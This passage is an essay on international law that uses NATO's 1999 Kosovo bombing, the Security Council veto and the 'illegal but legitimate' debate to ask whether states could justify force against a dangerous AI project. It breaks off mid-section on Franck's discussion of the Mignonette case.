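# Kosovo 1999 and "illegal but legitimate" force as a model for enforcing limits on AI

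## The law on force and the blocked Security Council

Several states come to believe that a laboratory in another country is close to building an AI system that nobody could control. They ask the United Nations Security Council, which can authorize military action, for permission to stop the project by force, but one of the Council's five permanent members vetoes the request. If the states bombed the site anyway, they would almost certainly break international law. Whether bombing it could still be right, and whether other governments would have reason to accept it, are separate questions, and the 1999 intervention in Kosovo is a well-known precedent for answering yes.

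In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia, without Security Council authorization, over the abuse of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, a panel that Sweden initiated, concluded in *The Kosovo Report* (2000) that the campaign was "illegal but legitimate" because it lacked the Council's approval but was justified by the circumstances. People now borrow the phrase because it lets them defend force that the Council has blocked without claiming that the force was legal.

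The Commission was not thinking about AI, and published proposals to use force against AI projects mostly rely on self-defence or on a treaty whose parties have consented in advance. Applying the Kosovo verdict to AI is therefore an argument by analogy. The target would be a dangerous AI project, meaning an effort to build AI that the states opposing it believe could cause a global catastrophe. The definition rests on belief because proof may come only with the catastrophe. The means would be unauthorized force, meaning military force without Security Council authorization and outside accepted self-defence. How far the analogy holds depends first on the law that made the 1999 campaign illegal.

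### The ban on force and its exceptions

The basic rule is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the organization's 1945 founding treaty. Members must refrain from the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or "in any other manner inconsistent with the Purposes of the United Nations". Because the ban covers threats, an ultimatum to switch off a data centre or see it bombed would fall under it even if no attack followed. A government would struggle to argue that a raid on one building is exempt because it takes no land and topples no government, since the UN's purposes include settling disputes by peaceful means.

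Self-defence is the exception that states invoke most readily. Article 51 preserves a right of "individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", where "collective" means that other states may come to the victim's aid. States using this right must report to the Council at once, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Governments have long disagreed about how early the right begins. Many accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might develop in a few years. A dangerous AI project doesn't fit either view well, because its builders may not intend to attack anyone and its neighbours fear an accident. A state could argue that harm on a large enough scale should count even if nobody intends it, but this would mean extending Article 51, and other states could reject the argument.

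The remaining exception is force authorized by the Council under Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council first determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade and communications. If it considers that these measures have failed or would fail, it can turn to military action under Article 42, so it need not try sanctions first.

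This procedure could apply to AI. The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", so the Council could decide that an attempt to build uncontrollable AI is one. The host state could not avoid enforcement by calling its laboratories a domestic matter, because the Charter's protection of domestic affairs does not extend to enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Under Article 25, members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions.

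The Council has no army, however. The Charter's drafters expected members to provide forces by special agreement, but Johnson (2014) points out in *Uniting for Peace* that no such agreement has ever been made. Since the early 1990s the Council has instead authorized willing states to use "all necessary means", a phrase understood to include armed force. Even a lawful strike on an AI site would therefore be carried out by a coalition, with the Council's permission.

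An alliance cannot authorize force in the Security Council's place. Article 53 of the Charter lets the Council use regional organizations for enforcement, but they may not take enforcement action without the Council's authorization. The only written exception concerns the enemy states of the Second World War. If governments formed a new alliance for AI security, even one with sound voting rules and a large membership, its vote to bomb a non-member's laboratory would have no more legal force than a decision by one government alone.

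### The veto

A Council decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes, and under Article 27 these must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The permanent members are China, France, Russia (which holds the former Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. In practice, a permanent member has to vote against a draft to stop it; abstaining or staying away does not block it. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over who should represent China and, as Johnson recounts, assumed that the Council could decide nothing of substance without it. The Council recommended military help for South Korea anyway.

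A veto can also block action before anyone casts it, because states rarely press for a vote they know they will lose. *The Kosovo Report* named Russia's fixed intention to veto any enforcement as the main factor that pushed NATO to act without a mandate.

The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on it in the Security Council, but only on decisions about peaceful settlement, under Chapter VI and one paragraph of Article 52. Chapter VII, which covers the use of force, has no equivalent rule, so a permanent member can veto force against itself. Some governments want the Council to observe the abstention rule more strictly, though even full compliance would not affect votes on force. *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston 2026) records that several of these governments circulated a draft resolution calling for stricter observance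 but did not table it during the session.

The veto matters a great deal for AI because the leading developers are in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and China (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot). Either country could veto a resolution authorizing an attack on a project in its territory, and it is hard to imagine that it wouldn't. This is a worse obstacle than the one NATO faced, because Yugoslavia had to depend on a friendly power's veto. A project in a third country would be more exposed, though a permanent member might use its veto to protect that project too.

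The veto protects the United States and China from Security Council action if they bomb a foreign laboratory, as well as if they build a dangerous system themselves. Either government could block any resolution condemning the attack or imposing sanctions for it.

Vetoes are fairly common. Gaston's table shows nine occasions between late March 2024 and April 2026. Russia cast a veto on five of them, once together with China, and the United States on the other four. France and the United Kingdom cast none. The subjects included a ceasefire in Gaza, the war in Ukraine, North Korea's weapons, Palestinian membership of the UN and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. China and Russia have since vetoed a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Since 2022 the General Assembly, in which every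 UN member has a seat, has had to hold a debate within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already dealing with the matter in an emergency session. The debate makes the vetoing state explain itself in public but does not revive the draft.

Whether a veto means that the Council has failed is debatable. Those who wanted the resolution will call the Council blocked, but Johnson doubts that any permanent member sees its own veto that way. The member believes that its vote saved the Council from an illegal or unwise decision, which is what the veto is for. After the Iran vote, China's representative told the Assembly that his delegation had acted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong", according to Global Issues. If China vetoed the bombing of a laboratory because the evidence of danger was thin, it would be odd to say that the Council had broken down. A coalition that wants to act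 anyway needs some reason to think the veto unreasonable, beyond having lost the vote.

### What the General Assembly can do

A coalition that loses in the Council can still go to the Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto. The procedure dates from the Korean War. When the Soviet delegates returned to the Council in 1950 and began vetoing resolutions on Korea, the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, proposed a way around the vetoes. The Assembly adopted it that November as *Uniting for peace* (1950), by 52 votes to 5 with 2 abstentions.

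The Uniting for Peace procedure applies when disagreement among the permanent members has stopped the Council from acting and there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Johnson thinks the disagreement must produce an actual veto, but United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) reports that in practice, and according to most scholars, the threat of one is enough. Nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can then call an emergency special session of the General Assembly. The Council's request is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. The session can open within 24 hours, which was important when the Assembly sat for only three months a year. The Assembly now sits almost continuously, so the emergency label mostly draws attention.

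A recommendation on peace and security needs yes votes from two-thirds of the members present and voting. If every member voted yes or no, that would be 129 states.

Under the UN General Assembly resolution, the Assembly can recommend armed force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. For a threat to the peace, it can recommend only milder measures. An unfinished AI system is at most a threat, however alarming the project, so an Assembly that kept to the resolution could not recommend, even unanimously, that an AI coalition bomb it. If the system had already escaped control and done great damage, its opponents could plausibly call that a breach, but by then a strike on the building might achieve nothing.

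A favourable vote would not change the law either. The Assembly's recommendations are not binding, and the procedure gives it no powers beyond those it already has under the Charter. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised in 1962 that matters requiring coercive action belong with the Council. Gaston notes that peacekeepers sent by the Assembly need the host state's consent. Johnson concludes that the resolution cannot justify force without some other legal ground, such as self-defence.

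The Assembly has used the procedure for many measures short of force. United Nations University counts eleven emergency special sessions and one regular session under it. In 1956 the Assembly called on Britain, France and Israel to leave Egypt and created the first UN peacekeeping force. In 2022 it called Russia's invasion of Ukraine an act of aggression. It came nearer to backing combat in 1981, when it asked states for military support for the Namibian liberation movement. It came closest over Korea, where it found that China had committed aggression and, in the summary of United Nations University's *Korea Peninsula (1950–1951)* (2024), "supported UN enforcement action", which was already under way on the Council's recommendation. NATO's members did not take the Kosovo campaign to an emergency session.

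The General Assembly could recommend an embargo on advanced chips for an AI project, much as it asked states in 1986 to stop oil shipments to South Africa. It could also set up an inquiry into the danger. Either would help a coalition show that it had tried means other than force, and a vote of 129 states would be good evidence that states outside the coalition shared its alarm.

### Legality and legitimacy

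Evidence of that sort bears on whether a strike is legitimate, not whether it is legal. A strike is legal if it complies with current international law, above all the UN Charter. A strike carried out despite a Security Council veto is therefore illegal unless it qualifies as self-defence.

Some lawyers find the law on unauthorized force less settled, at least for humanitarian intervention, meaning force used in another state without its consent to protect people there from mass abuse. In *Is Humanitarian Intervention Legal?* (2011), Ian Hurd finds that conventional accounts of the sources of international law can support either answer, and that the law's power here lies in its usefulness to states that want to justify their policies. In *Humanitarian Intervention*, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, calls for a new rule under which an intervention that met rigorous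 standards would not count as unlawful. He concedes that most scholars probably regard this kind of intervention as always illegal. Some of those scholars would still call certain cases "illegal but legitimate", the Commission's phrase, which has become the name of a position. These arguments don't automatically apply to AI, where the coalition mainly wants to protect its own people.

Legitimacy has two senses, and people arguing about Kosovo often switch between them. An act is morally legitimate if there was sufficient justification for it, which is a matter for argument and doesn't depend on what anyone thought at the time. It is legitimate in the sense of acceptance if other states treat it as justified, which can be measured by counting the states that vote for it, join in, or decline to condemn it.

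Cambodia shows that international acceptance can differ greatly from moral justification. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and drove out the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people. Vietnam's motives were largely strategic, but it is hard to argue that Cambodians would have been better off without the invasion, and many people now think it was morally justified. Most governments did not accept it. United Nations University lists Cambodia among the interventions to which the General Assembly responded by recalling the principles of territorial integrity and non-interference. The Assembly also voted to leave Cambodia's UN seat with the ousted Khmer Rouge, a decision that was widely accepted but had very little moral justification.

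A coalition that bombed an AI laboratory could end up in the position Vietnam was in after overthrowing the Khmer Rouge, but with less evidence to justify its use of force. The Khmer Rouge left mass graves as evidence of its crimes. A successful strike on a dangerous AI project would leave a ruined building but no catastrophe to show that the danger was real, so governments that had doubted the danger beforehand would have no new reason to believe in it.

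## NATO's 1999 air campaign and the response at the United Nations

When NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in 1999, it had evidence of existing abuses as well as a forecast. The UN Security Council had spent the previous year recording abuses in Kosovo, a province of Serbia with an ethnic Albanian majority, and had found that the situation there threatened peace. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, whose capital was Belgrade, by then consisted only of Serbia and the much smaller Montenegro.

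### From lost autonomy to Rambouillet

Kosovo ran many of its own affairs under the 1974 Yugoslav constitution. Belgrade revoked this autonomy in 1989, after Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, asserted that the province's Serb minority was at risk. Kosovo Albanians then faced discrimination in employment and civil rights. They built parallel institutions, and many wanted independence. Their resistance was mostly peaceful until an armed group, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), began attacking Serbian police and officials. In 1998 Serbian and Yugoslav forces responded with a much larger campaign, and the conflict became a war. The Commission estimated that the fighting had killed about 1,000 civilians by September.

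The UN Security Council adopted three resolutions on Kosovo in 1998. In March it imposed an arms embargo through Resolution 1160. In September it adopted Resolution 1199 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, demanding a ceasefire and expressing grave concern at the "excessive and indiscriminate use of force" by Serbian and Yugoslav forces. The vote was 14 to none, with China abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands All Parties End Hostilities and Maintain a Ceasefire* (1998). In October it adopted Resolution 1203, endorsing agreements in which Yugoslavia accepted international observers on the ground and NATO surveillance from the air.

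None of the three resolutions authorized force. In September the Council said only that it would consider further measures if Yugoslavia did not comply. *Kosovo: A "Good" or "Bad" War?* attributes the Council's failure to go further to the prospect of a Russian veto. The resolutions also reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty and territorial integrity, as Jonathan Charney (1999) notes in *Anticipatory Humanitarian Intervention in Kosovo*. NATO therefore went to war after the Council had found that a threat existed, but without the Council's authorization. A coalition worried about an AI project in the United States or China might not even get the Council to find that a threat exists.

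The ceasefire of October 1998 lasted about two months. After 45 Kosovo Albanians were reported massacred in the village of Račak in January 1999, the Contact Group, which included Russia and the main Western powers, called both sides to talks at Rambouillet, near Paris. The proposed accord offered Kosovo substantial self-government, with some 30,000 NATO troops to keep the peace. It would also have let NATO forces move freely through the rest of Yugoslavia, with immunity from local law. The Kosovo Albanian delegation accepted it in March, but Yugoslavia refused.

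It is hard to settle whether diplomacy had run out. Britain's representative told the Council on 26 March that governments had tried every means short of force, and Yugoslavia's representative described the offer as a choice between giving up territory and losing it to an attack (United Nations, *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force*, 1999). The settlement that ended the war in June restricted NATO's troops to Kosovo and gave civil administration to the UN. Ruth Wedgwood, in *NATO's Campaign in Yugoslavia* (1999), expected some people to wonder whether NATO should have offered its more flexible terms sooner. Perhaps it should have, though nobody can know whether Milošević would have accepted them before the bombing.

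### The bombing and the expulsions

The international observers left Kosovo on 20 March, and the first missiles struck on the evening of 24 March. NATO fought the 78-day campaign with about 1,000 aircraft and no ground army. Its pilots attacked military sites first and later bridges, power plants, factories and the state broadcaster. They also hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Commission concluded that NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians.

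Far more people died on the ground in Kosovo. The Commission estimated that about 10,000 were killed between March and June, most of them Kosovo Albanians. It counted some 863,000 refugees who left the province and another 590,000 people displaced inside it, or about 1.45 million in all. On the third day of the bombing, the US representative told the Council that more than 250,000 people were displaced. If both figures are roughly right, the total grew nearly sixfold during the bombing.

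This order of events makes the campaign harder to defend, because the mass expulsions of April and May can't have been NATO's reason for starting in March. Its grounds at that point were a year of killing and displacement and a well-founded fear of worse. Britain's representative therefore defended the bombing as an exceptional measure "to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe". Prevention is a weaker justification than rescue because it depends on a judgment about what would have happened otherwise.

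The bombing may also have made the catastrophe worse. China's representative said in June that a war fought in the name of humanitarianism had produced the greatest humanitarian disaster in Europe since the Second World War. Human Rights Watch's *Under Orders* (2001) blames Belgrade for the killings and expulsions, describing a coordinated campaign of terror organized at the highest levels of the Serbian and Yugoslav governments. That is strong evidence that soldiers were not merely taking revenge for air raids, but it doesn't establish that Belgrade would have driven out as many people, as quickly, if NATO had stayed away. Bosnia's representative suggested on 26 March that Belgrade planned to let NATO bomb while it hurried to finish the ethnic cleansing. If so, Belgrade was guilty of the expulsions, but the bombing affected when they happened.

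Most of the refugees went home soon after the war, which counts heavily in NATO's favour. But the number of people expelled is not enough to prove that force was necessary, since some of the expulsions may have been a response to the bombing.

A strike on a dangerous AI project would raise both difficulties. The coalition would be acting on a forecast, and a laboratory that expected an attack might rush to finish its system or move copies elsewhere. NATO's forecast drew on a decade of repression in Kosovo and on ethnic cleansing by Serb forces in the recent war in Bosnia, but there is no comparable record for an AI system that nobody has built yet.

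### The Council in March 1999

NATO never asked the Council for authorization. Louis Henkin (1999), in *Kosovo and the Law of "Humanitarian Intervention"*, thinks this was clearly because bombing after a veto would have been politically harder than bombing without having asked, and because a veto might also have complicated diplomacy over the crisis. So the Council never voted on whether to permit the war, and the votes it did take were on other questions.

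On the day the bombing began, Russia demanded a meeting of the UN Security Council. According to the Council's record, Russia's representative, Sergey Lavrov, said his country was "profoundly outraged". In a statement that day, *Secretary-General Deeply Regrets Yugoslav Rejection of Political Settlement* (1999), Secretary-General Kofi Annan blamed the Yugoslav authorities for rejecting a political settlement and said that force "may be legitimate in the pursuit of peace". But he added that the Council had primary responsibility for peace and security, as NATO's own treaty acknowledged, and that it "should be involved in any decision to resort to the use of force".

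Each side could quote half of that statement. Annan did not say that the bombing was legal, and he used the word "legitimate" about force in general, not about this campaign. Later in 1999 he spoke to the General Assembly of a "developing international norm in favour of intervention to protect civilians from wholesale slaughter". Wedgwood, who quotes the phrase, connects it with Annan's call for the Council to act in future crises. He hoped the Council would authorize such interventions, and he was not inviting alliances to act without its authorization.

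On 26 March the Council voted on a draft resolution from Russia, Belarus and India, of which only Russia was a Council member. The draft called NATO's action a "flagrant violation" of the Charter and a threat to international peace, and demanded that the bombing stop immediately and negotiations resume. Russia, China and Namibia voted for it, and the other twelve members voted against. Five of the twelve belonged to NATO: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and the Netherlands. The rest were Argentina, Bahrain, Brazil, Gabon, Gambia, Malaysia and Slovenia. The draft had almost no chance of passing, but Miller (1999), in *Russia's Move To End Strikes Loses*, reports that the scale of the defeat surprised many diplomats.

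India's representative complained that three permanent members had cast vetoes, and Canada's replied that there had been none. Canada was right, because a permanent member's vote against a draft is a veto only if the draft would otherwise pass, and this one was six votes short of the nine it needed. The three Western permanent members could have blocked it by themselves, but not having to do so helped NATO a good deal.

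The speeches were less favourable to NATO than the vote count. Malaysia's representative said that force should be a last resort and that the Council should authorize it, but objected that the draft ignored Yugoslavia's own excessive force. Slovenia's representative would have preferred Council authorization. Argentina's representative could not accept a text that left out the earlier resolutions and the humanitarian situation. These governments refused to condemn NATO on Russia's terms, and a vote to authorize the bombing in advance might have gone differently even without a veto.

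The vote is good but limited evidence that other states accepted the campaign. India's representative pointed out that China, Russia and India all opposed the bombing and that they represented half of humanity. Some 170 UN members had no vote because they were not on the Council. Ukraine, one of the few states outside the Council to speak, called force without the Council's authorization inadmissible but also blamed Belgrade for the breakdown of the talks.

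### Resolution 1244

The Council took up Kosovo again in May, when it called for aid workers to have access to the province. The United Nations' *Security Council Calls for Access for UN and Other Humanitarian Personnel* (1999) records that China and Russia abstained; the other thirteen members voted in favour. The more important negotiations took place outside the Council. On 6 May the foreign ministers of Russia and the seven leading industrialized countries agreed on principles for a settlement. Finland's president, Martti Ahtisaari, and Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, then presented a plan to Belgrade, which accepted it on 3 June. Yugoslav forces began to withdraw, and NATO suspended its bombing.

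On 10 June the Council adopted Resolution 1244 by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining. The United Nations' *Security Council, Welcoming Yugoslavia's Acceptance of Peace Principles, Authorizes Civil, Security Presence* (1999) lists Russia among the sponsors, alongside the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council authorized states and "relevant international organizations" to send a security force with "all necessary means" to carry out its duties. NATO supplied the core of the force, and a British general commanded it. The Council also asked the Secretary-General to set up a civilian administration to govern Kosovo, build local institutions and organize elections. The resolution required the KLA to disarm and provided for Kosovo to have substantial autonomy while formally remaining part of Yugoslavia.

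The force and the administration would stay for twelve months and then continue "unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Because the mission needs no renewal, a permanent member cannot end it with a veto. Ending it requires a new Council decision, which any permanent member can block.

Kosovo was not safe for everyone under UN authority. After the Yugoslav army left, more than 164,000 Serbs and 24,000 Roma also left, and many of the non-Albanians who stayed were beaten, abducted or murdered.

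### Did the Council approve the war afterwards?

Henkin believed that force by a group of states is unlawful unless the Council authorizes it, but he argued that the Council had "effectively ratified" NATO's action through Resolution 1244. In setting out the best case for NATO, he also cited the March vote, in which twelve members could be taken to have agreed that the bombing should continue. Charney disagreed, arguing that Resolution 1244 "did not retroactively legalize" the bombing and authorized only what foreign states did in Kosovo from then on. He said the Council limited the resolution in this way to avoid a veto.

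Charney's argument is more persuasive. A failed draft does not change the law. If a failure to condemn counted as authorization, any permanent member could authorize its own wars by vetoing the condemnation. NATO's defenders can fairly cite the twelve votes against the draft, which failed without needing a veto, as a sign of acceptance. But the Council authorizes force by adopting a resolution, and nobody had proposed one authorizing the campaign. *Kosovo: A "Good" or "Bad" War?* describes a wider habit of treating the Council's omissions as consent and cites the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as one example.

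The Council passed Resolution 1244 without endorsing the bombing, and several members made clear that their votes did not endorse it either. Russia's representative voted in favour but repeated that his government had "sternly condemned" NATO's action. Brazil had voted against the Russian draft in March, but its representative now warned of "problematic precedents" in the use of force without Council authorization. China's representative called the campaign a serious violation of the Charter and said China was abstaining partly because Yugoslavia had accepted the plan and the bombing had stopped. The Dutch representative hoped that NATO's critics would one day realize that the Charter was not the only source of international law, which suggests that the vote had not settled whether the bombing was legal.

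Milano (2003), in *Security Council Action in the Balkans*, argues that the international presence in Kosovo rested partly on Yugoslavia's consent, given in the agreements behind Resolution 1244, and examines whether those agreements were valid. The law of treaties voids an agreement obtained by force that violates the UN Charter. NATO's bombing produced Belgrade's acceptance, so anyone who relies on that acceptance to justify the outcome has to address whether the bombing was lawful.

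The Council's conduct looks more like a pardon than an authorization. It declined to order NATO to stop, then took over responsibility for the result, but never declared the bombing lawful. This fits fairly well with a 1991 prediction by the lawyer Oscar Schachter, whom Henkin quotes, that other states would probably pardon an intervention to stop atrocities if the need was evident and the humanitarian intention clear. Schachter thought it better to tolerate a particular violation than to adopt a rule that others could abuse.

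Henkin feared that governments would learn to act first and challenge the Council to stop them, relying on a friendly permanent member to block any attempt. A coalition enforcing AI limits this way would have less reason than NATO had to expect a resolution like 1244. In June 1999, refugees needed to return to Kosovo and the province had no functioning government, so even Russia had reasons to cooperate with NATO. After an air strike on a laboratory, the Council might have little to take over unless the host state agreed to inspections or to international control of what remained.

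## How lawyers judged the campaign

NATO went to war without agreeing on why the war was legal. *The Kosovo Crisis*, by Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, quotes an account that the alliance's Secretary General gave a year later. The allies had considered Yugoslavia's defiance of earlier Council resolutions, the UN Secretary-General's warnings of a humanitarian disaster, the risk of that disaster, the threat to regional peace, and the unlikelihood of another resolution soon. They decided that these factors together amounted to "a sufficient legal basis". The last factor is odd because it treats a probable veto as a reason for thinking force lawful.

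Guicherd observes in *International Law and the War in Kosovo* that NATO's public case on the eve of the bombing was more political than legal. Some of the vagueness seems to have been deliberate. Michael Matheson, a former legal adviser at the US State Department, later explained that many allies, including the United States, did not accept humanitarian intervention as an independent legal basis for force. By citing a mixture of factors, they avoided creating a doctrine that other states might misuse. Lawyers had to work out for themselves what the law allowed, and they reached very different answers.

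### Belgium's case that the war was lawful

At the end of April 1999 Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, in the *Legality of Use of Force* cases, and asked the Court to order a halt to the bombing. Most of the NATO governments avoided saying exactly what made the campaign legal. The United States told the Court that its justification lay in "a number of factors", and Canada, France, Italy and Portugal offered no explicit legal basis. Belgium offered one on 10 May, and its pleading remains the fullest legal defence any ally gave.

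Belgium first argued that the Council had given implied authorization, permitting force without saying so. It concluded that the Council's 1998 resolutions were "an unchallengeable basis for the armed intervention" because Yugoslavia had ignored their binding demands. According to Henkin, the United States apparently took a similar view, while the United Kingdom apparently thought it needed no authorization.

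The wording of the resolutions makes it hard to accept that they authorized force, because a promise to consider "additional measures" implies that the Council would have to decide again. Around the votes on Resolutions 1199 and 1203, Russia and China also told the Council that they had let the texts pass only because the texts did not authorize force. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos point out that no member objected to this interpretation at the time.

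A defender of Belgium could reply that the Council's practice has often gone beyond the Charter's text. Franck (2001), in *When, If Ever, May States Deploy Military Force Without Prior Security Council Authorization?*, gives two examples: coalitions acting with the Council's permission are themselves an improvisation, and the Council endorsed a West African force in Liberia after it had gone in. But the Council explicitly commended that force and never did the same for NATO. *Kosovo: A "Good" or "Bad" War?* adds that reading permission into carefully negotiated resolutions reduces the Council's authority every time, especially when a permanent member does it. If governments also came to treat a demand for inspections of an AI laboratory as permission to bomb it, Russia or China would have good reason to veto the demand.

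Belgium then asked the Court to go further and recognize a right of armed humanitarian intervention. It argued that the campaign was compatible with Article 2(4) because NATO was protecting fundamental rights and preventing a catastrophe that the Council had foreseen, not attacking Yugoslavia's territorial integrity or independence. Belgium claimed "no shortage of precedents" and listed the interventions by India in East Pakistan, Tanzania in Uganda, Vietnam in Cambodia, and West African states in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Britain's defence secretary had already told the House of Commons that force to avert a humanitarian catastrophe rested on an "accepted principle".

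Most lawyers reject this reading of Article 2(4). The Charter's drafters meant the words about territory and independence to strengthen the ban, and the International Court refused to treat them as a loophole in its first case, decided in 1949, which concerned Britain's unauthorised minesweeping in Albanian waters. The remaining argument rests on custom, which requires a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law permits or requires the practice. Belgium's precedents are weak on the second requirement, because the intervening states had generally claimed self-defence. Vietnam's invasion is a particularly poor example, because so many governments refused to accept it.

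NATO's own members gave little sign of believing that international law allowed humanitarian intervention. Of the nineteen, only Belgium and the United Kingdom clearly claimed such a right, though the Netherlands came close. Germany's foreign minister said in October 1998 that NATO's decision "must not become a precedent". Reactions elsewhere were mostly hostile. The Non-Aligned Movement, then 114 states, called for an immediate end to hostilities, and in September 1999 the foreign ministers of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, rejected the "so-called right of humanitarian intervention".

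The argument still has serious defenders. Greenwood, who appeared for the United Kingdom at the Court, supported the right and relied partly on newer practice, such as the protection of the Kurds in northern Iraq from 1991. *Forcible Humanitarian Action in International Law* calls the certainty that such force is unlawful a "widespread myth" among international lawyers. Even if the right exists, there would have to be limits on how states use it. *Kosovo: A "Good" or "Bad" War?* argues that the bombing did too much harm to one civilian population and, without ground troops, too little to protect the other. *Kosovo's Antinomies* defends the air campaign as the best feasible option, arguing that an invasion would have caused more collateral damage and lost public support in the NATO states that mattered most. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the air campaign was good enough.

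The International Court of Justice never ruled on whether the bombing was legal, so neither side can cite it as having decided the question. On 2 June 1999 it refused to order a halt because it found, on a first look, that it had no jurisdiction, and it removed Yugoslavia's cases against Spain and the United States from its list. It said it was "profoundly concerned with the use of force in Yugoslavia", which raised "very serious issues of international law". In December 2004 it dismissed the other eight cases because Serbia and Montenegro, as Yugoslavia was by then called, had not been a party to the Court's statute when it sued. A coalition that used force to enforce limits on AI might also avoid a ruling, since the Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

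### Unlawful, and nothing more

Franchini and Tzanakopoulos estimate that most commentators think the campaign was unlawful. They agree, and they consider the claim that it was nonetheless legitimate legally irrelevant. They argue that NATO could rely on neither of the UN Charter's exceptions to its ban on force, and that no third exception had developed. Kofi Annan came close to this position in his annual report for 1999, where he warned that enforcement without Security Council authorization "threatens the very core of the international security system".

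An obvious objection to the strict view is that it bars governments from using force to stop a massacre whenever a permanent member of the Security Council blocks intervention. Lawyers who hold that view can answer that the Charter deliberately puts peace first. Governments can nearly always find a good cause for a war they want, so an exception for good causes would also allow wars fought on pretexts. Governments can still legally use sanctions, diplomacy, aid and criminal trials, although none of these is likely to stop soldiers who are already carrying out a massacre.

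The strict view covers what a government must admit if it breaks a law it is convinced is wrong in a particular case, but not whether it should break it. If NATO's members had taken this view, they would have had to say that they were breaking the law and owed Yugoslavia reparation. None did, and no court or UN body ordered them to pay.

### Simma's thin red line

Bruno Simma, a German international lawyer who later became a judge at the International Court of Justice, agreed that NATO had no legal basis for force but thought the breach was slight. In *NATO, the UN and the Use of Force* (1999), he wrote that "only a thin red line" separated NATO's action from legality. In his view, NATO was pursuing aims that the Security Council shared and lacked only its permission.

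Simma did not want NATO to make a general policy of breaking the law, which he thought was very different from breaking it as a last resort for reasons as convincing as those in Kosovo. He accepted that the breach might harm NATO when other states copied it. To reduce that danger, he wanted governments to explain what made Kosovo unusual, so that nobody could easily use it as a precedent.

Simma used the phrase "thin red line" in analysing NATO's position before the bombing campaign, when the alliance had threatened force but not yet used it. The phrase is therefore poor evidence that the bombing itself stayed close to the law.

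Antonio Cassese, an Italian judge and the first president of the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, replied to Simma in the same journal. His paper, *Ex iniuria ius oritur* (Cassese 1999), denied that the breach was minor. Governments that had broken Article 2(4) before had at least claimed self-defence, however dishonestly, and so had shown the Charter some respect. NATO had offered no justification under the Charter. Cassese also did not see how calling the case exceptional could keep it so. He asked what would restrain powerful states, or others, the next time, once the powerful had found that they could ignore the Charter and suffer nothing worse than public criticism.

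Simma's best answer is that declaring an exception at least forces the next government to argue its own case. This offers some protection, but it depends on other governments examining that case carefully, which is difficult if the attacker is an ally or a major trading partner.

### Cassese's seed of a new rule

Since Cassese expected others to follow NATO's example, he preferred to set terms for them. His Latin title, which reverses an old maxim, means that law arises from wrongdoing. He held that NATO had acted unlawfully but that its breach might gradually lead to a new customary rule, an exception to the Charter's system comparable to self-defence. He proposed six conditions for it:

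1. Crimes against humanity are killing hundreds or thousands of innocent people, and the government is committing them, supporting them or has collapsed and cannot prevent them.
2. The government has consistently refused to cooperate with the UN or other international organizations. If it has collapsed, it is unable to stop the crimes and will not let outsiders in to help.
3. The Council cannot take coercive action because its permanent members disagree or one of them uses its veto.
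4. The states concerned have exhausted every peaceful means that the urgency of the situation allows.
5. A group of states decides to act, not one dominant power alone or with a client or ally, and most UN members support the action or at least do not oppose it.
6. The states use force only to stop the atrocities, in proportion to that need, and cease when they have done so.

Cassese thought the Kosovo campaign largely matched his list. His evidence is weakest on the attitude of other states. He relied on two facts: the Council had defeated the Russian draft, and nobody had asked for an urgent meeting of the General Assembly. But a government might stay quiet for many reasons, including fear of the United States. The protests from the Non-Aligned Movement and others are also hard to reconcile with "no strong opposition".

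A more technical objection concerns the rank of the rule Cassese wanted to change. Many lawyers regard the ban on force, or at least its core, as a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement and that only another rule of the same rank can modify. On that view, an illegal war by nineteen states could hardly begin to change it. Cassese replied that new standards quite often emerge from breaches of old ones, which is true of custom in general. But the states that break a rule must also claim a right to do so, and most of the NATO governments had carefully avoided claiming one. *What, eat the cabin boy?* (Franck, 2002) quotes the International Court's 1986 statement that reliance on a "novel right" might help to modify custom if other states shared it in principle.

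Within months Cassese himself judged it "premature" to say that a customary rule had emerged. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos think this is still the case.

Cassese's conditions would do little to help a coalition enforcing limits on AI, even if they became law. A laboratory trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, is not committing crimes against humanity, however reckless it is. Cassese also ruled out force in a slowly developing crisis that diplomacy might still resolve. And a coalition acting largely to save its own citizens falls outside humanitarian intervention as Kolb defines it. The coalition would need a different rule and would have to build support for it almost from nothing.

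### Franck's nominal penalty

In 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic. After about three weeks in an open boat, two of the survivors killed the cabin boy, who was very ill, for food. An English court rejected necessity as a defence to murder and sentenced both men to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

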